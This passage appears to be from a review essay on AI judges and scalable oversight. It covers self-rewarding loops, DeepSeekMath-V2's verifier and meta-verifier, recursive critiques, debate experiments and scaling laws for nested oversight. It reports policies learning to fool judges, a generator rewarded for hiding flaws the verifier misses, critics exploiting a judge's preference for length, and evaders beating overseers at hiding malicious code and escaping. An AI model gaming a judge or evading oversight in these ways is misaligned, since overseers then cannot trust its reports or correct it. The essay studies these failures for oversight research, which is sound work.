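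Theory points the same way. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, using a simplified reward equal to the log-probability that the model gives its own answer. Their central quantity is

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where y\*(x) is the model's most likely answer to prompt x. If that answer has a probability of 25% on every prompt, κ is 4, and if it has 80%, κ is 1.25. Under the paper's assumptions, the influence of a high initial κ fades exponentially over the rounds. But κ does not depend on whether the most likely answer is right, so a model that is confidently wrong does as well by this measure as one that is confidently right. The proof explains how a loop can become stable, which is a different matter from becoming accurate.

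*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, calls it "meta-evaluation drift" when stacked model judges come to agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. It warns that a shared preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy, can grow stronger at each level. Some developers still use one model to judge both the answers and its own judgements. *ReflectRM* (2026), for instance, describes a judge that compares two answers and then compares its own analyses of them.

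Later work has made the drift easier to detect. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes re-scoring a fixed set of items whose human labels never change. If the judge's scores on those items change, the judge must have changed, because the items and labels have not. Wu and colleagues' test against human rankings worked in a similar way. A fixed set cannot reveal errors that occur only on new kinds of answers.

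The clearest way to limit the drift has been to break the closed loop by training the top level on human judgements. DeepSeekMath-V2 does this with experts' labels. Wang and colleagues' *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also limits how much its meta-verifier can affect the reward. A judgement with the wrong verdict scores 0 however good its reasoning looks, and one with the right verdict gets 1 plus any bonus the meta-verifier awards. A biased meta-verifier can therefore misdirect the bonus, but it cannot make a wrong verdict score higher than a right one. Meta-Rewarding had no such limit, because it had no record of which verdicts were right.

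## A trained checker for a proof-checker: DeepSeekMath-V2

Unlike the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* learned from mathematicians. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the system in November 2025. It writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. A program can't grade such proofs against an answer key, because many problems have no final answer and a right answer can follow from a wrong argument. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof only after someone translates it into a formal language. DeepSeek instead trained a language model to look for mistakes in the prose proofs.

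### Full reward for invented flaws

DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis that listed a proof's flaws and ended with a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier's reward was:

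$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

An exact match earned 1, a score off by half a point earned 0.5, and a score at the opposite end of the scale earned 0.

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it leaves out a case. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but only because it marks a valid step as wrong. The verifier still earns the full reward of 1 because the scores match. A model that uses the verifier's analysis to revise its proof may rewrite the valid step and still leave out the case.

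DeepSeek therefore asked the experts to rate the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. DeepSeek instructs the meta-verifier to go back to the proof and check whether each reported flaw exists and whether the analysis describes it accurately. An analysis gets 0 if every reported flaw is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all the reported flaws are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it contains inaccurate statements or a score that doesn't fit the flaws.

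The verifier's reward then became a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required parts and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier that objected to a valid step now gets a reward of 0 instead of 1, if the meta-verifier recognises that the step is valid. A verifier that calls a fatally flawed proof perfect also gets 0, whatever its rating, because R_score is zero.

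### The rise from 0.85 to 0.96

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied the training reward. The rise could therefore mean that the verifier had stopped inventing flaws, or that it had learned to phrase invented flaws in a way the meta-verifier accepts.

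The first explanation is more likely here than it would be in a closed loop, because the meta-verifier had learned from expert ratings. But DeepSeek did not report expert ratings of the analyses before and after this training, or how closely the meta-verifier agreed with experts. A few hundred expert ratings would have helped a lot to show which explanation is right.

DeepSeek trained the improved verifier on both sets of expert scores, so a single model could now do both verification (analysing proofs) and meta-verification (rating analyses of proofs). If such a model misunderstands a theorem, it may make the same mistake in both tasks.

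### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

The policy in this system is a proof generator, and at first its reward was simply the verifier's score. DeepSeek noticed that when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The developers then made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

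R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and R_meta is the verifier's rating of the generator's self-assessment. The formula and the rating rules imply the following rewards.

| The proof | The verifier's score | The generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | No flaws, score 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor flaw | 0.5 | Reports the flaw, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
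| Minor flaw | 0.5 | No flaws, score 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | Reports the flaw, score 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | No flaws, score 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses | 1 | Reports the flaw, score 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw that the verifier misses | 1 | No flaws, score 1 | 1.00 |

In the first five rows, the reward favours honesty, and it favours fixing the flaw even more. The incentive reverses in the last two rows, where a generator that admits a fatal flaw the verifier has missed loses 0.24. Training therefore encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier can detect.

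### Labelling proofs automatically

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. This is the repair regress, and it would normally mean more expert annotation in every round. DeepSeek first made the experts faster by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. It then automated the process:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
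2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs m meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

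This procedure entirely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training, but the experts' earlier scores and ratings still shaped the models that ran it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the procedure could work. Let n be 16 and k be 1, and suppose each analysis has a 0.3 chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof. If the analyses are independent and the meta-checks confirm every real flaw, the chance that the system labels the proof correct is

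$$0.7^{16} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. Sixteen weak readings add up to a strong one.

The meta-checks are meant to control false alarms. Suppose each analysis of a correct proof has a 10% chance of inventing a flaw. With sixteen analyses and no meta-checks, about 81% of correct proofs would get at least one false alarm, and the system would label them as flawed. If five meta-checks review each report and each is right 80% of the time, a majority would confirm an invented flaw only about 6% of the time, so at most about 9% of correct proofs would be labelled as flawed. The meta-checks would raise the chance of labelling the bad proof as correct only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

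These figures depend on the analyses being independent. Suppose instead that each analysis has a 0.6 probability of finding any given flaw in one half of all flaws, and never finds those in the other half. The average is still 0.3, but sixteen analyses now miss half of the flaws, and adding more would not help. The system always labels a proof correct if its only flaw is of a kind the verifier cannot detect.

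Such a label can also preserve the blind spot. If a later version of the verifier detected the flaw and scored the proof 0, its reward against the stored label of 1 would be 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, so training would make the verifier less likely to report the flaw.

### Flaws that nobody reports

The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that an analysis reports, not flaws it misses. If an analysis finds nothing wrong with a proof, the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept that analysis as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors". This did little harm while experts scored the proofs, because a verifier that missed a fatal flaw got no score reward. Once automatic labels replaced the experts' scores, the verifier received no penalty for a flaw that every analysis missed.

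A meta-check can also look for errors the verifier missed. *ScalePRM* (2025), which describes training verifiers without ground truth, prompts the reviewing model to look for these as well as false alarms. But looking for missed errors means going through the solution again, and a model that overlooked an error the first time may well overlook it again.

More recent models still miss many flaws. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated from beginning to end. Their meta-verifier compares each verifier's analysis with the expert's, so it can penalise omissions. Having the expert's analysis makes the task fairly easy, and the meta-verifier agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

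| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, 25 of which had structural gaps, such as an incomplete argument, even though it rarely left such gaps in its own proofs. Avoiding a mistake and spotting it in someone else's work seem to be partly separate skills. However, the benchmark is harder than everyday checking because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts had disagreed.

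They also trained their own verifier, and its results provide a rare test of the independence assumption. On 94 held-out proofs, it rejected 77% of the invalid ones. The researchers then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did, which raised the rejection rate to 85%. If each run had independently missed 23% of the invalid proofs, all eight would have missed the same one less than once in 100,000 cases. Instead, all eight missed 15% of them. The sample is small, but chance can't explain a gap that large. When one model rereads a proof, it mostly makes the same mistakes again, so the 0.3% in the worked example is far too optimistic for hard proofs.

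Some evidence points the other way. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems, in which a verifier using GPT-5.5 checked 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects. It accepted 17, and experts in each field agreed with all 17. That is impressive for research mathematics, though 17 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. A strict verifier can be useful to a mathematician who wants only a few proofs to read. To provide training labels, it would also need to avoid rejecting correct proofs, and these figures don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

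### Reasons for stopping at two levels

DeepSeek did not train a third model to check the meta-verifier. It justified relying on meta-checks by arguing that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and that models need fewer examples to learn to do it. This is plausible in mathematics. If the verifier reports that step 7 divides by a number that might be zero, the meta-verifier has one line to inspect, whereas finding the flaw means checking every line. If each level of checking is easier than the one below, a second level trained on expert ratings could be reliable enough that no third is needed. Researchers have tested a similar claim on people who critique one another's critiques.

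The argument doesn't cover cases where the verifier reports no flaws, since confirming that a proof has none is as hard as checking the proof in the first place. DeepSeek also published no comparison of how accurately its models check proofs and how accurately they check critiques of proofs. The argument may not apply to preferences either. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang and colleagues) found that models judged critiques of chat answers much less accurately without a human critique for comparison. A critique of a chat answer can be true but trivial, and one can't tell whether it matters from any single line of the answer.

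The other support for the automatic labels is one sentence in *DeepSeekMath-V2* reporting that "quality checks" found them well aligned with expert judgement. The paper gives no sample size or rate of agreement. Overall agreement could also be misleading. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, and the system's only mistake is to label 50 of the flawed ones correct. It would agree with the experts on 95% of the proofs, yet 50 of the 150 proofs it labels correct would be flawed. A check for missed flaws would have experts re-examine only the proofs labelled 1, meaning correct.

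### What the experts graded

Humans graded some of the reported results, and the system's own verifier graded others. The verifier graded proofs for 91 problems of Chinese school-competition standard, on which the DeepSeek generator beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested. This comparison favours the generator because it was trained to meet the verifier's standards and the other two models were not. The verifier also graded proofs for 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which improved over up to eight rounds of writing and self-correction.

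Experts graded the contest results, which are much stronger evidence.

| Contest | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

Both olympiad scores were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the easier half, the model beat a gold-medal version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think.

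The contest results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Every problem that the experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64, and on the others the generator usually identified real faults in its own work. With this much computation, the verifier seems to have judged proofs well on the 24 contest problems. This also supports the automatic labels, but only indirectly, because the experts graded the best proof from a long search, not a typical proof from training.

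Other models have since beaten the IMO score. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* in July 2026 that a model from the Chinese company RedNote had achieved full marks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before, the same 83.3%. In the same month as Chen's report, Kong and colleagues published their results on missed flaws, so proof-checking was still unreliable even though proof-writing had improved.

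### Filtering votes on general tasks

DeepSeek had already used a simpler second level outside mathematics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge trained for general requests. For each request, it writes its own criteria, critiques the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Because the criteria differ each time, the researchers sampled many judgements and added up the scores.

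Some of those judgements are poor, so they trained a meta reward model to filter them out. This discriminative model reads a judgement and outputs a number predicting whether its verdict matches the correct label. Only the half of the judgements with the highest numbers count towards the result. Suppose four judgements score answers A and B as 8–6, 7–5, 3–9 and 4–8. The totals favour B by 28 to 22. If the filter removes the last two judgements, A wins by 15 to 11.

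| Judgements sampled | Overall benchmark score, all votes counted | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Eight filtered judgements beat 32 unfiltered ones, so filtering helped more here than quadrupling the number of samples. The filter was much worse at picking a single best judgement. Keeping only the top-rated one out of 32 gave a score of 71.5, barely above the result of counting every vote.

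DeepSeek-GRM's filter was trained on whether verdicts were correct, not on expert ratings of the reasoning, so it scores a judgement highly even when it is right for bad reasons. But its training labels are easy to get, because any preference dataset can supply them. In these tests the filter only selected among finished judgements and no judge was trained against it, so its errors could not grow as Meta-Rewarding's did.

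### Meta-verification beyond proofs

Several 2026 projects apply to everyday requests the later, stricter version, in which the reasons count towards the training reward. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a judge only if it picks the right answer and a meta-verifier finds the decisive reason in its explanation. In the paper's example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. According to the reference explanation, the first answer is better because it is kind. A judge that prefers the same answer for its bullet points gets no reward.

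Training a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised the share of its correct verdicts that had the wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3. Training it with R-Align instead reduced the share to 29.2%. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the R-Align judge averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks. With the verdict-only judge it averaged 59.4, almost the same as the 59.1 it reached with the original judge.

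Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this one penalises explanations that omit the decisive reason, because it has a reference that states that reason. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced those references. For HelpSteer3 it merged human annotators' comments, but for most of the training data it was told only which answer was better and had to infer why. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the explanations in the benchmark tests. By its own grading, its judgements had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. Writing the references and grading its own judgements gave it an obvious advantage. Lai and colleagues compared its grading with human grading on 53 judgements and found close agreement, with an F1 score of 0.90. All 53 came from a different model, so they don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro grades its own judgements too generously.

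Human references avoid this loop. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that two quite different models gave almost identical scores when matching a judge's reasons with annotators' reasons. The matching step therefore seems to need little further checking, and the main expense is getting people to write the reasons. They also expect human annotation to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Penalising omissions carries a risk too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding a judge for how many of the human points it covers, without penalising irrelevant ones, tends to cause reward hacking, and they use a measure that accounts for both coverage and irrelevant points.

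For images, a rule can replace the trained meta-verifier. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to decide whether a picture matches its description and, if not, to draw a box around the error. A program then scores the box by dividing the area it shares with a reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.671 on a benchmark of visual checks, compared with 0.670 when another model graded written explanations and 0.654 before training. The rule is also about a thousand times faster to compute. It leaves no second model for a policy to fool, but it needs a reference box for every error in the training data.

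Zhang and colleagues also question DeepSeek's choice to multiply the two rewards. A verifier that gets the verdict wrong then gets no training signal about where the error is, so a weak verifier gets little practice at locating errors. Training the two skills on separate copies of the data raised the score from 0.671 to 0.680, and that of an older 7-billion-parameter verifier from 0.661 to 0.668. Both gains are small, and nobody has yet reported the same comparison for proofs.

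## People judging critiques of critiques

DeepSeek stopped at two levels because it expected reviewing a reported flaw to be easier than finding one. If checking keeps getting easier at each further level, the regress may not need to be broken. Each check can depend on another, as long as the last is a judgement that a person can make reliably. That person would then supervise work they could not have judged directly.

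### A plan and its worst weakness

The idea comes from recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed for tasks whose results people cannot evaluate unaided. People first train an agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps them judge the next agent's work on a harder task, and so on. To train an agent to write novels, for instance, people would use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters, each already trained for its narrower task.

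Leike has also given a simpler example. One agent proposes a plan, x, and another names its worst weakness, y. A person decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan on that basis alone. If φ(x, y) means that plan x is acceptable despite objection y, the planner is looking for a plan that makes this statement true:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

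The claim is that there is a plan that no objection defeats. The person checks only one objection but draws a conclusion about all of them. This inference is valid only if every serious flaw can be stated as an objection that a person can check, and the second agent finds and reports the worst one. RLAC depends on its critic in the same way.

If the second agent finds a fatal flaw 70% of the time, and the person then recognises it as fatal 90% of the time, 37% of fatally flawed plans get through. A third agent that critiques the objections might raise the person's 90% but not the second agent's 70%, because, like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it reviews only reported flaws.

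Some flaws are easy to check but very hard to find. If a plan relies on a large number being prime and the number isn't, anyone who is given a factor can confirm the mistake by division, but there may be no agent that can find one. Leike discusses this case in a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He replies that the assistant can still point out that the plan offers no evidence that the number is prime, and people can reject the plan for that reason. Rejecting such plans is safe, but it rules out good plans that rest on correct hunches. Leike accepts that the method "won't scale indefinitely" and argues that it only has to work for long enough to supervise useful research on AI alignment.

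Leike argues more broadly that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. The 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Leike also concedes that work designed to deceive a reviewer may be much harder to evaluate.

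Recursive reward modelling still needs human judgements at every level, but it makes each one easier. Leike and colleagues proposed that people judge each assistant's task separately, then use the assistants to judge the harder task. They left open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next.

### Critiques among people

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether critiques get easier at each level. Two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. A critic read and assessed both answers, then chose an answer, which could differ from both. At the second level, another critic read the question, the two answers and two critiques of them, then chose an answer. At the third level, the critic also read two second-level critiques before choosing.

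Each higher level uses more people's work, which could by itself raise accuracy. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with majority votes that took about the same effort. A second-level critique requires two answers, two critiques and a final judgement, which makes five pieces of work. The same effort could produce a majority vote among five answers, or among three critiques of the same two answers.

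The 32 annotators all had bachelor's degrees, and each task had 64 questions from Chinese exams.

| Task | One answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
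| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

The researchers tried a third level on two of the tasks. Accuracy rose to 93.8% in mathematics and 67.2% in English reading.

Each of the 64 questions is worth 1.6 points, and the standard error of a typical score is about 6 points (about 4 for the highest mathematics scores). The rise in mathematics from 66% to 91% is much too large to be chance. The further rise to 94% is a difference of two questions and could be chance, as could most of the other steps between neighbouring levels. But accuracy rose at both steps on all five tasks, which is better evidence than any single result. The average gain was 11 points for the first critique and just under 5 for the second level.

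Much of this gain came from the extra effort. Over the five tasks, second-level critiques averaged 80.3%, against 78.8% for a vote of three critiques and 75.8% for a vote of five answers. The advantage over the vote of critiques is about one question per task. These results support getting a second opinion that engages with the first, but they are weak evidence on whether critiquing a critique is better than collecting more critiques.

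It is also unclear whether the task itself became easier. Annotators grew more confident at each level, but the average time fell from 18 minutes to 10 in Chinese reading and stayed at about 15 in mathematics. Higher-level critics also had more worked material to draw on, and some probably solved the problem themselves. If annotators' errors were independent, both original mathematics answers would have been wrong about 11% of the time, and more often if some questions were hard for everyone. Yet only 6% of the third-level judgements were wrong. The gap is only about three questions, but it suggests that critics sometimes found an answer nobody had given them, which a person supervising work beyond their own ability could not do.

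### People judging a model's critiques of itself

In the next experiment, Wen and colleagues used harder questions, on which the models mostly did better than the annotators. A model from the Qwen 2.5 family wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and people made only the final judgement.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Model's answer | Person alone | Person critiquing answers | Person at second level | Person at third level |
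|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who had read the model's answers did better than they or the model did alone. That is encouraging, because in the English task the annotators were far weaker than the larger model. But almost all the benefit came from reading the model's answers rather than the critiques. The average across the four settings was 39% for people alone, 62% for a critique, and 64% at both the second and third levels.

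The third level scored lower than the second in three of the four settings, by one, three and two questions, and higher by five questions in the other. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so these differences are too small to show whether a third level helps or hurts, let alone that accuracy keeps rising with each level.

The researchers also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since its answers to those would not vary. When the model always gets a question wrong, every answer in the chain is likely to share an error, so the experiment excluded the questions on which this kind of oversight is most likely to fail.

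### When both answers are wrong

The third experiment used models at every level, and higher-level critiques mostly failed to improve on the original answers. There were some gains on hard questions. With Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels. But the researchers had picked questions on which the model's first answers did badly, so part of the rise may only reflect bad luck in some of those answers.

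Sorting the results by what each critic had to read helps to explain the failure.

| What the critic read | Model | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | Gemma 2 9B | 42.3% | 46.5% | 51.1% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Two wrong | Gemma 2 9B | 13.6% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
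| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When its inputs disagreed, each model did about as well as chance. When they agreed, it nearly always gave the same answer, right or wrong. The main exception is Gemma's first critique, which gave the right answer in 14% of the cases where both earlier answers were wrong. However, it also gave the wrong answer in 36% of the cases where both were right, so some of its corrections may have been luck.

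A simple model shows what follows from this pattern. Let w be the chance that both original answers are wrong, and d the chance that exactly one is right. If a critic accepts whatever the two agree on and picks the right one with probability s when they differ, its accuracy is:

$$(1 - w - d) + s\,d \;\le\; 1 - w$$

With s = ½, this equals the accuracy of a single answer, so the critique adds nothing. Better critics raise the accuracy, but even perfect ones can't raise it above 1 − w, however many levels there are. Suppose each answer is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers are wrong 16% of the time and the limit is 84%. If one model wrote both answers and they are wrong together 35% of the time, the limit is 65%. A chain of critiques therefore can't fix cases where both original answers are wrong, unless someone at a higher level can solve the problem from scratch.

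*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a stricter limit. If each judge in a stack sees only what the previous one passes on, no later judge can have finer information than an earlier one. Wen and colleagues' critics could return to the question and the original answers, which avoids this limit in principle, but the models seldom used this option.

People can also pick up a shared error from a critique. In a very small trial, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four people rate a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four found the work easier than a full review. Their closer agreement might mean that they assessed the paper better, or only that they had all read the same list of faults.

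### How many steps should a chain have?

A chain can also extend across generations of models, as in nested oversight, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to evade it. It rates both on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Oversight succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

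Suppose the strongest model's general ability is Δ points above the first overseer's, and n equal steps divide the gap. Suppose also that an overseer has an advantage of a points against an evader of the same general ability, and that skill at the contest rises point for point with general ability. The researchers' formula then reduces to:

$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n\, -\, a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

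More steps make each contest easier but add more chances to fail. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives these chances of success.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Extra steps help only if the task already favours the overseer. Even then, they help only a little for a gap of this size, though they matter more when the gap is larger.

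Engels and colleagues estimated the real advantages by having language models play four games. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success at a 400-point gap was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden malicious code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape. Debate's higher figure is only slightly above chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time.

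The researchers played only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains by multiplying the chances for each step. This assumes that the steps are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that errors in a real chain might compound or cancel out. The models are also old and were playing assigned roles. The formula is more useful than the percentages because it shows that a long chain can't make oversight succeed in a contest that overseers tend to lose.

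### Debate with stronger models

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is closely related to recursive reward modelling. Two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, so the objections and replies that recursive reward modelling spreads over several agents appear in one exchange. Unlike a debate judge, Wen and colleagues' critics could reject both sides.

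Experiments with more recent models better test how much each extra turn adds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, debate improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer's defence. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

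Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where debate helped, leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. This fits Wen and colleagues' results, which also levelled off, although here one independent critique clearly helped.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In one of the failed pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of the reviewed verdicts when it had input only from the proposer, but in 16 to 31% when it also had input from a critic. It had started to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but this suggests that adding a level can make the level above it check less.

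None of these experiments trained a model against the final judgement, so they bear on the trust regress but not the repair regress. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train one. They taught a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker, frozen model as judge. Without the critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

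When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy fooled it sooner, but giving the policy an extra turn to reply to the critique made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when a policy is learning to exploit the judge than when the judge is only labelling finished answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs its critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, but the limit prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors, which is another instance of the repair regress.

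The judges in both studies were models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange generated by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when people read an exchange in which a single adviser, assigned to argue for one answer, was questioned.

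The comparison is less decisive because the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and guessing would have scored 50%. Still, the result suggests that people can use an exchange of arguments to correct a mistaken belief. Model judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When several similar models deliberated together, a judge that was the only one with the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it.

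### Ruling on one alleged error

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of Leike's plan example. It compares models on mathematics that people can't fully check. Eight models wrote 352 questions, answered one another's questions and looked for specific errors in the answers. An answer counts as correct if no alleged error is upheld. Other models rule on each allegation, and people decide only when those models disagree.

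This took about 90 hours of human work for 2,464 answers. The resulting ranking matched the models' scores on existing mathematics contests fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions, usually agreed with the human rulings, and the ranking hardly changed when it replaced the people. On this kind of task, judging a specific allegation seems much easier than solving the problem.

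The method works only where someone can point to a checkable error in a wrong answer, such as a bad step in the algebra or a claim with a counterexample. Marro and colleagues accept that this may not hold for ethics or creative writing, which are closer to the questions that preference labels usually cover. They also say that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct.

Marro and colleagues estimated how often wrong answers survive by comparing pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. They take this difference as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. But the comparison can't detect an error that both models make, because their answers would agree.

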